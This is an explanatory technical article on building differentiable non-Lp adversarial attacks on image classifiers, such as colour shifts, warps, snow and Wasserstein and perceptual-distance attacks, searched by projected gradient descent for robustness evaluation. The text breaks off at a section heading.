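# Making non-Lp adversarial attacks differentiable so that projected gradient descent can search them

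## What a non-Lp attack is and how projected gradient descent searches it

A non-Lp adversarial attack is a method for finding a change to an image, such as a colour shift, a rotation, heavy compression or falling snow, that makes a classifier get the image wrong. Most research is on Lp attacks, which add a small amount to each pixel. Both kinds of attack usually follow the gradient of the classifier's loss, and much of the difficulty with non-Lp attacks is getting a useful gradient.

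An image classifier is a function f that takes an image x, a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and returns a label such as "pig". Most classifiers today are neural networks with millions of adjustable weights. To train one, engineers choose a loss L(f(x), y), a number that is lower the more confidence the network assigns to the correct label y. They compute the gradient of the loss, which lists how fast the loss changes as each weight changes, then change each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. They repeat this over many images.

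An attacker can apply the same calculus to the image by holding the weights fixed, computing the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and changing the input to raise the loss. In the standard example, from Mądry and Kolter's tutorial slides *Adversarial Robustness*, a network labels a photograph "pig" with 91% confidence, then labels it "airliner" with 99% confidence after someone adds a particular noise pattern multiplied by 0.005. The altered photograph is an adversarial example, an input designed to make the model err.

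Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, recommend starting every evaluation from a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The usual goal is to make the model output any wrong label. An attacker with white-box access knows the whole model, including its weights, while a black-box attacker can at most send it inputs and see the outputs. Evaluators mostly grant white-box access, partly because a defence that depends on secrecy tends not to last and partly because the gradient is hard to get without it. The capabilities are the changes the attacker may make to the image, and Lp and non-Lp attacks differ in which changes they allow.

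### The Lp threat model and the one-pixel shift

An Lp norm turns the difference z between two images into a single number. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) gives the two common versions:

‖z‖₂ = √(Σ zᵢ²)

‖z‖∞ = max |zᵢ|

Under an Lp threat model, the attacker may submit any image x + δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, which can stay small when many pixels change a little. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value, so an L∞ limit lets the attacker change every pixel by up to that limit. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a common choice is the L∞ norm with ε = 4/255, or four of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

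The limit exists because a change with a small enough norm cannot alter what the picture shows. But two images can look alike and still lie far apart in norm, as Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) point out in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) give the simplest case, which is shifting the whole picture by one pixel.

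Suppose a greyscale image 224 pixels on a side is black on the left half and white on the right, and it slides one pixel to the right. One column of 224 pixels goes from 1 to 0 and nothing else changes. The L∞ distance is 1, about 64 times the limit of 4/255. The L2 distance is √224, or about 15, whereas noise that moves every pixel by the full 4/255 has an L2 size of only 3.5. Photographs have softer edges but many more of them, and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) traces the large distances to those object boundaries. It calls the shift a "blind spot" of Lp attacks. Raising ε does not solve the problem, because an L∞ limit of 1, which would admit the shifted image, would also admit every other image.

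Training against Lp attacks does not remove the blind spot from the model either. In *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations and their Composition*, Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022) tested a classifier trained to resist L∞ noise on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 images. It classified 84.9% of clean images correctly, 56.6% under an L∞ attack, and 18.5% when the attacker could instead pick the worst of a grid of small rotations and shifts. An ordinary classifier without this training got 25.9% on the same rotations and shifts.

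There is also a practical argument for looking past Lp. Gilmer and colleagues searched for a real system whose attackers would need their changes to be undetectable, and found no compelling one. Their examples of real attackers include people who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing matches, cropping or re-filming the picture to get past automatic matching. Viewers can see the change and do not mind. Carlini and colleagues accept that the Lp threat model is "highly limited" but defend work on it because it is precise, and because a model that fails against small pixel noise will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too. This is a fair reason to keep running Lp tests, but not to treat a good Lp score as general robustness.

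### The general form of an attack

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, put a wide range of image changes into one form. Their benchmark, ImageNet-UA, includes attacks that imitate wood grain, glitches, snow and compression, and each is a function A that takes the clean image and some attack parameters δ and returns the altered image:

x′ = A(x, δ)

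The perturbation set, meaning all the altered versions of x that the attacker may use, is

S(x) = { A(x, δ) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

and the attacker looks for the member of it on which the model does worst:

maximise L(f(A(x, δ)), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

An Lp attack is the special case A(x, δ) = x + δ. In every other case, the norm limits the parameters δ but does not directly limit how much the pixels change. For the rotations and shifts of Engstrom and colleagues, δ is three numbers, an angle and two distances. For snow, it is the brightness of the flakes. *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2018) renders images from three-dimensional scenes and lets δ be the lighting or the shape of the object. Limiting such parameters does not guarantee that the picture stays recognisable, so the designer has to check that separately.

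Papers write the search with different signs. Kaufmann and colleagues write it as minimizing the loss. Liu and colleagues subtract a gradient, but of a cost they define as the negative of the usual loss. Cevher (2024), in the lecture course *Mathematics of Data*, objects that the method known as projected gradient descent is actually an ascent. In each case the attacker raises the loss on the correct label, so the update has a plus sign when written in terms of the usual loss.

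### The update, the projection and the chain rule

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, owes its standing in this field to Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who used it both to attack networks and to train them to resist attack. Carried over from pixels to attack parameters, one step is

δ ← Π( δ + α · sign(∇δ L(f(A(x, δ)), y)) )

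Here α is the step size, and the sign function keeps only the direction in which each parameter should move. The projection Π moves the result to the nearest point in the allowed set. Under an L∞ limit, this means clipping each parameter to the range from −ε to ε. Under an L2 limit, a δ longer than ε is scaled down to length ε, and the step usually uses the gradient scaled to a fixed length instead of its signs. For their plain L∞ attack on ImageNet, Kaufmann and colleagues took 50 steps of 0.004 with a limit of 4/255, or 0.0157, so a pixel's perturbation that starts at zero and keeps moving in one direction needs clipping as early as the fourth step.

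That leaves the gradient with respect to δ, which the chain rule supplies:

∇δ L = Jᵀ ∇x′ L

The term ∇x′ L measures how the loss responds to each pixel of the altered image. It is computed by running the network backwards, as in training, and is the part that needs white-box access. J is the table of derivatives of A, and it contains the response of each pixel to each attack parameter. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so for a rotation with two shifts J has 150,528 rows and three columns, and the product reduces all the pixel derivatives to three numbers. Automatic differentiation software computes this product without writing out the table, provided that the designer has built A from operations with known derivatives. Liu and colleagues had to write a new renderer to get J for light and shape.

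### An example by hand

Suppose an image x has two pixels, a = 0.6 and b = 0.4. A classifier computes the score 2a − b and predicts the correct class if the score exceeds 0.6. The clean image scores 0.8. The attacker may shift the brightness of both pixels by the same amount δ, with |δ| ≤ 0.3, so the attacked image is A(x, δ) = (0.6 + δ, 0.4 + δ). Its score is 2(0.6 + δ) − (0.4 + δ) = 0.8 + δ.

The loss is the negative of the score, and its derivatives with respect to the two pixels are −2 and +1. Both pixels change one for one with δ, so J is a column of two ones, and the chain rule gives the derivative of the loss with respect to δ as −2 + 1 = −1. Darkening the first pixel raises the loss and darkening the second lowers it, but a brightness shift that darkens both raises it overall. With α = 0.1, the search moves δ from 0 to −0.1, −0.2 and −0.3, and the score falls to 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5.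 The second step brings the score exactly to the threshold, which is enough to lose the class, and the third brings it below. A fourth step would move δ to −0.4, and the projection would return it to −0.3.

An attacker who can change each pixel separately could reach the threshold by darkening the first pixel and brightening the second by only 0.067 each. The brightness attack needs a change of 0.2. So a model could withstand every change of up to 0.05 per pixel and still be fooled by a change in lighting, which is well outside that range.

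A must be differentiable almost everywhere. A kink at a few isolated values of δ is harmless because the search rarely lands on one. The derivative must also be nonzero. If the brightness control in the example moved only in steps of 0.1, A would be constant between steps, the gradient at the start would be zero, and PGD would never leave δ = 0, even though the set still contains the successful value of −0.2.

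The remaining condition, that the gradient leads toward a high loss, is harder to check. If a loss curve has a low hill at δ = +0.1 and a high one at −0.3, with a valley between them, a search that starts on the slope of the low hill climbs it and stays there, even though every derivative along the way is correct. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe the same problem in defended models, some of which consist of differentiable operations but have gradients that don't lead to a high loss. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) plots the loss surface of one such model and finds it so spiky that plain gradient search is unlikely to succeed. A transformation A can also make the loss surface spiky, even when the model's own surface is smooth.

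### The worst case, and what a weak search does to the score

An evaluator could instead try random values of δ. In the two-pixel example, a random brightness shift breaks the classifier one time in six, so a few tries would probably expose the fault. Random testing is likely to miss rarer faults. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure, and without one the system looks the same as a system that never fails. An attacker who searches for the failure can tell the two systems apart, and if a capable attacker finds nothing, accidental conditions are unlikely to cause a failure. Kaufmann and colleagues compared random and optimised attack parameters on a standard ResNet-50, a widely used image network. Its average accuracy across their eight main attacks was 55.2% with random parameters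 and 1.6% with optimised ones.

A model's robust accuracy is the share of test images it still classifies correctly after the attack. This figure is an upper limit, because the search may have missed a δ that breaks one of the surviving images. Any adversarial example it does find proves a failure, so a weaker search can only overestimate robustness. Kaufmann and colleagues found that DINOv2, a large vision model, kept 15.3% accuracy under plain PGD with an L∞ limit of 4/255 but 0.0% under a stronger gradient attack with the same limit. The same error has made whole defences look stronger than they were. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that a leading conference had accepted in 2018 and found that seven owed their apparent strength to unusable gradients. They broke six of those completely and the seventh in part.

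Even an exact robust accuracy would be an average over images. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that a robust accuracy of 90% does not show which images are easiest to attack or how small a change would fool the model.

Experiments give good reason to trust PGD for L∞ noise. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at local maxima of the loss that were far apart but had nearly equal values, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they conceded that isolated higher maxima might exist. But those experiments concern A(x, δ) = x + δ, and the result does not automatically carry over to other attacks. On the ImageNet-UA attacks, gradient search cut accuracy to 7.2%, while a random search with 1,000 tries per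 image left it at 74.1%. On rotations and shifts, Engstrom and colleagues found that gradient search cannot reliably find the worst case. All these transformations have derivatives that a computer can evaluate, so differentiability alone does not guarantee that gradient search will find the worst input.

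## Choosing the parameters to optimise and the limit on them

The designer of a non-Lp attack first chooses which parameters the search may change and by how much. These choices define the perturbation set, and therefore which perturbations a robust accuracy covers. They also determine whether projection, the step that returns δ to the allowed set, takes one line of code or requires solving a separate optimisation problem.

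### How many parameters

An attack that rotates and shifts a 224 × 224 image has three parameters: one angle and two shifts. An attack that moves every pixel separately has 100,352 parameters, two displacements per pixel, and one that changes the colour values freely has 150,528.

More parameters give the search more ways to raise the loss. Under an L∞ limit, a step of size α along the signs of the gradient raises the loss by about

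α · Σ |∂L/∂δᵢ|

so every parameter with a nonzero derivative adds to the gain. In the two-pixel example of the previous section, the derivatives of the loss were −2 and +1. An attacker who sets the pixels separately gains 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3 from a step of 0.1. The brightness attacker has one parameter that moves both pixels together, so the two effects partly cancel and the gain is 0.1. Extra parameters can also free a search that has got stuck. Any rotation is also one particular field of pixel displacements, so when no small turn of the image raises the loss, moving pixels individually may still do so.

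Adding parameters can make the altered image less realistic, as Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) found in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*. They recolour an image with a single function from old colours to new ones. Pixels of the same colour change together, which preserves edges and shading, so they could let each red, green or blue value change by up to 0.1 (about 25/255), compared with the usual 8/255 for pixel noise. Their parameters are the new colours at the points of a grid laid over the colour space, with interpolation between points. When the grid had many levels of brightness, the search sometimes recoloured light and dark versions of a hue quite differently. For example, it might turn the light parts of a white car green and the dark parts purple. They settled on 16 levels of brightness and 32 levels on each of the other two colour axes.

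The number of parameters can overstate the attacker's freedom. That grid has 16,384 points and therefore 49,152 parameters, but a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values to change. Each of its 1,024 pixels depends on the eight grid points around its colour, so at least half of the grid has no effect on any given image. The rank of J, the table of derivatives of A, is a better measure because it counts the independent ways in which the pixels can respond, which here cannot exceed 3,072.

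### What to optimise and what to leave to chance

Some features of a transformation are awkward for a gradient. In the snow attack of Kaufmann and colleagues, the flakes are the nonzero entries of a mostly empty array, and moving a flake means emptying one entry and filling another, a jump with no useful derivative. The designer can draw such features at random, hold them fixed for the whole search, and optimise the rest. If the flakes changed places at every step, the brightness values from one step would apply to different flakes at the next. Six attacks from ImageNet-UA show how the work divides:

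| Attack | Random or fixed | Optimised | Norm and medium budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | positions of the flakes | brightness of each flake | L2, 15 |
| Kaleidoscope | the polygons and their starting colours | fill colour, brightness of border pixels | L∞, 0.1 |
| Polkadot | centres and colours of the circles | size of each circle | L2, 3 |
| Mix | a second image from another class | share of the second image at each pixel | L2, 10 |
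| Blur | a blurred copy of the image | share of the blurred copy at each pixel | L∞, 0.3 |
| Pixel | the division into blocks | degree of pixelation in each block | L2, 5 |

An attack's random settings can cause most of the accuracy loss before any optimisation. In one test by Kaufmann and colleagues, a ResNet-50 classified 75.2% of clean images correctly. Kaleidoscope polygons with random settings cut this to 6.3%, and optimising them cut it only a little further, to 4.3%. Random snow left accuracy at 74.8%, but optimised snow reduced it to 3.1%. The kaleidoscope score for this network therefore mostly measures its robustness to random clutter, while the snow score depends almost entirely on the search. Running the unoptimised version of an attack as a control shows how much of the accuracy loss comes from the search.

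Fixing the random part also limits the perturbation set to one arrangement of flakes or polygons. A model that classifies an attacked image correctly under that arrangement might misclassify it under another. When Kaufmann and colleagues repeated their benchmark with five random seeds, the average scores of two models had standard deviations of only 0.1 and 0.04 percentage points. These stable averages are not evidence that a model would classify any single image correctly under every arrangement.

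### The norm, the budget and a one-line projection

An L∞ limit caps the change to each parameter separately, while an L2 limit caps the combined change across all parameters. With the medium snow budget of 15, measured in L2, the attacker can change 225 flakes by 1 each or 22,500 flakes by 0.1 each. L2 suits attacks where a few large local changes are acceptable, and L∞ suits those where every change should stay small. The budgets in the table have different units, so snow at 15 is not necessarily stronger than blur at 0.3.

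When the parameters have different units, such as degrees and pixels, each needs its own limit. The allowed set is then a box with unequal sides. Laidlaw and Feizi tried such a box for colour, with limits of 0.1 for red, 0.05 for green and 0.15 for blue, because the eye notices changes in green more easily.

Projecting δ takes one line of code, which clips it for a box or rescales it for a ball. Neither operation involves the image, the transformation or the classifier, so the projection is exact and takes almost no time, however complicated A is. A can end by clipping pixel values to the range from 0 to 1 without breaking the limit, because the limit applies to δ.

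### Smoothing the parameters

A limit on size still lets neighbouring parameters take opposite values, which tears a warped image apart or makes a recoloured one blotchy. Laidlaw and Feizi wanted similar colours to change in similar ways. They could enforce the size limit by clipping, but found the smoothness condition hard to enforce directly, so they turned it into a penalty. With δⱼ for the colour change at grid point j, and the sum running over neighbouring grid points, the attacker's problem becomes

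maximise L(f(A(x, δ)), y) − λ · Σ ‖δⱼ − δₖ‖₂

with λ = 0.05. A penalty is a price, and the search will pay it whenever a rough recolouring raises the loss by enough. The perturbation set then has no definite edge, which Kaufmann and colleagues wanted to avoid. For several of their attacks they put the smoothing inside A by running a Gaussian filter, a weighted average over nearby positions, across the parameter field before using it. They added such a filter to an existing warping attack to make it work on high-resolution images, and used it in blur and mix to keep the effect continuous from pixel to pixel.

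A small filter with weights ¼, ½ and ¼ can smooth a row of parameters. If the parameters alternate between +ε and −ε, the filtered value at every position is ½ε − ½ε = 0, so the jagged pattern has no effect. If they all equal ε, the filter leaves them unchanged. Because the weights are positive and add up to one, no filtered value can exceed ε. The largest possible jump between neighbours falls from 2ε to ε, and a wider filter lowers it further. The filter therefore guarantees smoothness, and the projection still takes only one line of code. The filter is also linear, so the chain rule passes the pixel gradients back through it easily. The attacker can no longer use sharp patterns, including any that would have fooled the model. The filter width is in effect a second budget, so a score means little unless the width is reported with it.

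### Design criteria and the case against generative models

Kaufmann and colleagues wanted attacks that are fast, easy to optimise and precisely bounded, preserve the meaning of the image, carry over to other datasets, and have an adjustable strength. Most of this follows from writing the attack as A(x, δ) with a limit ε on δ. The bound is exact, ε sets the strength, and most of their attacks run about as fast as ordinary PGD. To check that the attacks preserved meaning, they had people label the attacked images.

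They rejected attacks built on generative models, which are networks that produce images from a list of numbers called a latent code. They argued that such attacks are often hard to bound and prone to instabilities, and that they depend on an extra model. A generator G does fit the general form. If z is a code that reproduces x, the attack is A(x, δ) = G(z + δ), and projection is again one line. But distance from z is a poor measure of how much the image changes, since steps of the same length might slightly change the lighting or replace the object. There may also be no code that reproduces x exactly, in which case the image has changed before the attack begins. And a generator trained only on faces is no use for attacking a bird classifier.

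A single large diffusion model, which turns noise into an image over many small denoising steps, can cover most kinds of photograph, and this weakens the last complaint. Diffusion models help less with the others. A limit on the latent code is just as indirect, and the gradient has to pass back through the denoising steps as well as the classifier, which takes more memory and time. The designer needs a limit on the images themselves to specify how far the result may differ from the original.

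### Limiting the distance between images

The alternative to limiting δ is to let the attacker change pixels freely and limit some distance d between the original and the result:

S(x) = { x′ : d(x, x′) ≤ ε }

One attack can then cover recolouring, warping and noise together, as long as d matches what people see. The projection becomes the difficult part, because after each gradient step PGD has to find the nearest image that satisfies d(x, x′) ≤ ε. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* that formulas for this projection exist for a few Lp norms, but that nobody can derive one for most other distances, so existing PGD methods do not apply to them.

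#### Perceptual distance

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, would ideally limit how different two images look to a person. Since no one can compute that, they use LPIPS, a distance between the internal activations of an image classifier. The classifier processes both images, and its activations at each layer and position are scaled to length one across the channels. Dividing each layer by the square root of its width times its height, and joining all layers into one long vector φ(x), gives

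d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

In a study with paid online raters, Laidlaw and colleagues found that this distance correlated well with human judgements across seven types of attack.

The measuring network can be the network under attack or a separate one. If it is the network under attack, each model has its own perturbation set, so two models' robust accuracies at the same ε are measured over different sets of allowed images.

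Their first attack is a perceptual version of PGD, in which even the gradient step becomes hard. Under an L2 limit, the best small step is along the gradient of the loss. Under LPIPS, the best step v raises the loss as much as possible for a fixed change in φ. If Jφ is the table of derivatives of φ, the direction of v solves

JφᵀJφ v = ∇L

For a 224 × 224 colour image, the matrix on the left has about 22.7 billion entries. Laidlaw and colleagues avoid building it by approximating the solution with five rounds of the conjugate gradient method, which needs only the product of the matrix with a vector. They compute that product by running the network forwards and backwards.

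Then comes the projection. The set of images within a given LPIPS distance is not convex, meaning that a straight line between two allowed images can pass outside it, and finding the nearest allowed image exactly is impractical. One of their approximations is bisection, which searches the line from the candidate back to the original for a point inside the limit. The other is based on Newton's method. It uses the excess r = d(x, x′) − ε and repeats

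x′ ← x′ − (r + s) · ∇r / ‖∇r‖²

with a small overshoot s = 0.01, until r is no longer positive, usually after two or three rounds. Both return an allowed image, but not necessarily the nearest one. By the paper's cost formula, with three projection rounds and a single network for both jobs, a step takes 12 forward and 11 backward passes, where ordinary PGD takes one of each.

The second attack, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack, avoids projecting at every step by charging for any excess:

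maximise L(f(x′), y) − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

The penalty is zero inside the limit and grows in proportion to the excess outside it. The right penalty weight λ is unknown in advance, so Laidlaw and colleagues start at 0.01, run the whole search, multiply λ by ten if the image ends up outside the limit, and run it again, for five rounds in all. If the image is still outside after that, they project it back inside. A faster version raises λ during a single run and skips the final projection. It can return images outside the limit, so they use it only for training. The full Lagrangian attack was the strongest they tested at a given level of visibility, and reduced the most robust classifier in their study to 2.4% accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

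An attacker can also fool a distance computed by a neural network. A strong search using ordinary LPIPS may find images that are close by LPIPS but plainly different to a person, and the raters' agreement with LPIPS on existing attacks does not rule this out. *R-LPIPS* (2023) tests how often LPIPS agrees with people about which of two altered images is closer to an original. It reports that adversarial training of the metric improves this agreement considerably under attack and leaves it mostly unchanged otherwise. It also uses the new metric in both perceptual attacks.

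#### Wasserstein distance

Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, limit the work needed to turn one image into the other by moving brightness between pixels. They scale the images so that the brightness of each adds up to one. A transport plan Π lists how much brightness goes from each pixel i to each pixel j, and Cᵢⱼ is the distance between those pixels. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

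d(x, x′) = min over Π ≥ 0 of Σ Πᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ, where Σⱼ Πᵢⱼ = xᵢ and Σᵢ Πᵢⱼ = x′ⱼ

If a white digit slides one pixel across a black background, the new image is at distance 1 from the original, because all of the digit's brightness has moved by one pixel.

Computing this distance is itself an optimisation problem, and projection is a harder one. Given the image w after a gradient step, projection finds the image z that minimises ½‖w − z‖² among the images that a plan of cost at most ε can reach from x. For one colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image, the plan has 1,024 × 1,024 entries, or about a million unknowns, and PGD has to solve this projection problem at every step.

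Wong and colleagues made the problem tractable by adding the term (1/λ) · Σ Πᵢⱼ log Πᵢⱼ, which favours plans that spread brightness over many routes. The solution then has the form

Πᵢⱼ = uᵢ · exp(−ψCᵢⱼ − 1) · vⱼ

and a version of the Sinkhorn algorithm finds it by cycling through three updates. It rescales the rows of the plan to match x, rescales the columns to match the projected image, and adjusts ψ, the price of transport, toward the value at which the total cost fits the budget. They also let brightness move only within a 5 × 5 neighbourhood, which leaves 25 destinations per pixel instead of 1,024. One projection took 30 to 40 cycles of about 0.02 seconds each for a batch of 100 images. Over the maximum of 400 PGD steps, that is four to five minutes per batch for projection alone. With a radius of 0.1, a tenth of the cost of the one-pixel slide, the attack cut a CIFAR-10 classifier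 from 94.7% to 3%.

Approximate projection made the attack much weaker than it could have been. Wong and colleagues had argued that the approximation was still valid because its output lies inside the ball. Wu, Wang and Yu (2020), in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, measured how far inside the output lies. They took two random vectors at distance 0.797 and projected one onto a ball of radius 0.5 around the other. A correct projection lands on the boundary, at 0.5, but the approximate one landed between 0.267 and 0.437 from the centre, depending on the weight of the extra term. With a radius of 1, the point was already inside the ball and should not have moved, but the projection still pulled it in to between 0.356 and 0.555. In an attack, this pulls the image back toward the original after every step, so a search with small steps stays near the centre.

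Wu and colleagues fixed this by searching over the transport plan Π instead of the pixels. Each pixel of the attacked image is the total brightness arriving there, x′ⱼ = Σᵢ Πᵢⱼ, so Π replaces δ and the limit on image distance becomes a limit on the parameters. The conditions on Π are linear. For any fixed penalty on transport, finding the best plan splits into a separate, easy problem for each source pixel. Halving the range of possible penalties about 15 times finds the right one and gives a practically exact projection. At a radius of 0.005, this attack left a CIFAR-10 network with 3.4% accuracy, against 65.6% for the old attack at the best setting that ran without numerical errors. At the setting Wong and colleagues had used, the old attack left 85.7%.

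Clipping pixel values is harmless when the limit is on δ, but here it causes a problem because it removes any brightness above 1, so the two images no longer have the same total. Wu and colleagues therefore add a final correction that satisfies both the pixel range and the distance limit, though it weakens the attack. Without the correction, the 3.4% would have been 0.2%, and some of those images would have been invalid. Hu, Salman and colleagues measured how far clipping pushes images past the distance limit in *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (2020). The original attack often used less than half of the allowed distance, so clipping rarely pushed images over the limit. With their stronger attack, clipping left images over the limit by 50% on average and sometimes by more than 200%. They instead enforced the pixel range inside the Sinkhorn projection. This raised the time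 for attacking the test set of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, from 34 to 78 minutes. Starting each projection from the previous one's solution reduced it to 38 minutes.

Hu and colleagues also found a flaw in the threat model. Scaling every image so that its pixel values sum to one discards its overall brightness, so a dimmed image is at Wasserstein distance zero from the original. When they divided the pixel values of the MNIST digits by 30, a model trained to resist Wasserstein attacks misclassified 86% of the images. Their definition requires the total brightness to stay the same.

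A general solver can replace these hand-made projections. Liang and colleagues adapted one that needs only a distance with derivatives almost everywhere, and that reports how far its answer breaks the limit and whether further progress looks possible. Combining the thousands of pixel-range conditions into one made it practical, though it can still take about ten times as long as an automatic version of PGD. It is also sensitive to the choice of loss. Under an L∞ limit of 0.03 on CIFAR-10, the PGD variant lowered accuracy to 69.4% with the usual cross-entropy loss, but the solver lowered it only to 88.7%. With a loss based on the gap between the correct class and its closest rival, the two were nearly equal, at 67.7% and 68.2%. The solver's check on the limit is worth copying with any method, by computing d(x, x′) separately for each finished image and counting only those within ε as successes.

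## Colour attacks and sequences of transformations

A colour attack can shift a whole image with one parameter or give each pixel three parameters. Much of the design work is deciding which pixels or colours have to change together. An attacker can also combine colour changes with one another and with rotation and noise, but then has to choose the order in which to apply them.

### Brightness, contrast, saturation and hue

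In *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (2022), Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues turned four ordinary photo-editing adjustments into gradient attacks with one parameter each. In the formulas below, c is a pixel's red, green or blue value, and M and m are the largest and smallest of the three.

| Adjustment | New value | Derivative with respect to δ | Allowed δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | c + δ | 1 | −0.2 to 0.2 |
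| Contrast | δ · c | c | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Saturation | M − δ(M − c) | c − M | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Hue | colour at angle H + δ | ±3(M − m)/π for one channel, 0 for the other two | −π to π |

Saturation is (M − m)/M, which is 0 for grey and 1 for a pure colour. Multiplying it by δ while holding hue and M fixed also multiplies the gap between each channel and the largest one by δ, which gives the formula in the table.

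In the chain rule, these derivatives weight the pixel gradients. All pixels have equal weight for brightness, bright pixels have more weight for contrast, and grey pixels have zero weight for saturation. Clipping then returns all values to the range from 0 to 1. Clipped values contribute no gradient, and a contrast factor of 1.3 clips every pixel value that was above 0.77.

Transformations with the same name can use different formulas. Kornia, an open-source library of differentiable image operations, includes a contrast function that blends the image with its mean grey level and a saturation function that blends it with a grey copy. A contrast factor of 0.7 in the table darkens the whole image by 30%, whereas blending with the mean leaves the average brightness unchanged. The intervals can also differ. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) draws saturation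 and contrast factors at random from 0.1 to 1.9, an interval three times as wide as the one in the table. Accuracy under contrast changes is therefore hard to interpret without the formula and the interval.

With the limits in the table, most of these attacks are mild. In tests by Hsiung and colleagues, a standard ResNet-50 classified 76.1% of clean ImageNet images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 72.5% under the saturation attack, 71.8% under contrast and 69.2% under brightness, but to 50.9% under hue. Training against L∞ noise made some of these losses worse. On CIFAR-10, the brightness attack lowered a standard network's accuracy by about three points (95.2% to 92.1%) and a noise-trained network's by ten (87.0% to 77.0%).

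Hue stands out partly because its limit is generous enough to let the attacker turn any colour into any other. This is acceptable if the label does not depend on colour, but in some tasks it does. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) trains robot-control models on images with widely varied brightness, contrast, sharpness and saturation, but leaves hue alone. In normal conditions these robots never grasped an object of the wrong colour, and the paper concludes that preserving hue was enough for them to tell colours apart. An attack on such a model needs a narrow hue limit so that it does not change the correct answer.

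### The trouble with hue

Hue is an angle on a colour wheel, with red at 0, green at 2π/3 and blue at 4π/3. The usual conversion from RGB picks a formula according to which channel is largest:

H = (π/3) · ((G − B)/(M − m) mod 6) if red is largest

H = (π/3) · ((B − R)/(M − m) + 2) if green is largest

H = (π/3) · ((R − G)/(M − m) + 4) if blue is largest

A pixel with red 0.8, green 0.4 and blue 0.2 has a hue of 60° × 0.2/0.6 = 20°. Shifting the hue by 10° raises green to 0.5 and leaves red and blue unchanged. Green keeps rising until the hue reaches 60°, where it equals red, and then red starts to fall. Only one channel changes at a time, and every 60° a different channel starts changing. The derivative jumps at these switches, but the jumps are harmless because the pixels of a photograph reach them at different shifts.

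PyTorch's *adjust_hue* shifts hue cyclically, so a hue that passes the end of the range reappears at the start. Hsiung and colleagues instead write the new hue as H + δ clipped to the range from 0 to 2π. Taken literally, this would give every pixel that passes either end the same red hue. However, their published code, IBM's *composite-adv*, lists Kornia as a dependency, and in Kornia shifts of −π and π both give the complementary colours, so the experiments probably wrapped the hue rather than clipping it.

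Projection can stop the search too early when the allowed interval is the whole circle. The angles δ = π and δ = −π produce the same image, but clipping treats them as opposite ends of a line, so a search that reaches π stops there even if the loss keeps rising just past it. Removing the clip and letting δ go beyond ±π fixes this. Clipping is correct for a narrower interval.

Grey pixels have no hue, so Kornia assigns them zero, which means red. Near grey, the hue is unstable. If M − m is 0.01, a change of 0.005 in the middle channel shifts the hue by 30°. This instability becomes visible when an attack *adds* saturation, because two barely distinguishable greys may become different strong colours. It is harmless when the attack only shifts hue, since grey looks the same at every hue, or multiplies saturation, since the saturation of grey stays at zero. *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (Hosseini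 and Poovendran, 2018) shifted the hue of all pixels by one random amount and added another to their saturation. The attack reduced a VGG16 network to 5.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a leading robust model to 8.6%, but Laidlaw and Feizi object that it produces green skies and purple grass. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for having people judge adversarial images, screened its participants for colour blindness before testing this attack, which is a sensible precaution for any colour attack.

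When a colour shift is the only attack, the hue and saturation of the clean image are constants, so the gradient passes only through the conversion back to RGB. When an earlier transformation with its own parameters feeds into the colour shift, the gradient also has to pass through the conversion to hue, using the formulas above. The remainder operation needs no surrogate gradient, because its slope is 1 everywhere except at the jump, but the division by M − m makes the gradient very large near grey. Kornia includes a small constant in the conversion for numerical stability. *transform layers*, a file of research code, computes hue with an arctangent instead, which differs from the usual hue by at most about 1.2°. This removes the switching between formulas but not the instability at grey.

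### A separate colour shift for every pixel

The HSV attack in ImageNet-UA converts the image to hue, saturation and value (HSV) and runs PGD directly on each pixel's three numbers, instead of applying one global shift. At medium strength, Kaufmann and colleagues allow each number to change by 0.03 and take 50 steps of 0.012, so a number can reach its limit in three steps. Anyone who reimplements the attack first has to establish the units of hue, because 0.03 is about 11° if hue runs from 0 to 1 but less than 2° if it is in radians.

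They also apply a Gaussian filter to the image because it improves the optimisation. It probably helps because neighbouring pixels often have different channels responding to hue, so their gradients point in unrelated directions, and the filter averages these gradients over a neighbourhood during backpropagation. But unlike a filter over the parameters, a filter over the image blurs it even when δ is zero. An evaluator should measure accuracy at δ = 0 to separate the effect of the blur from that of the colour change.

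### ReColorAdv

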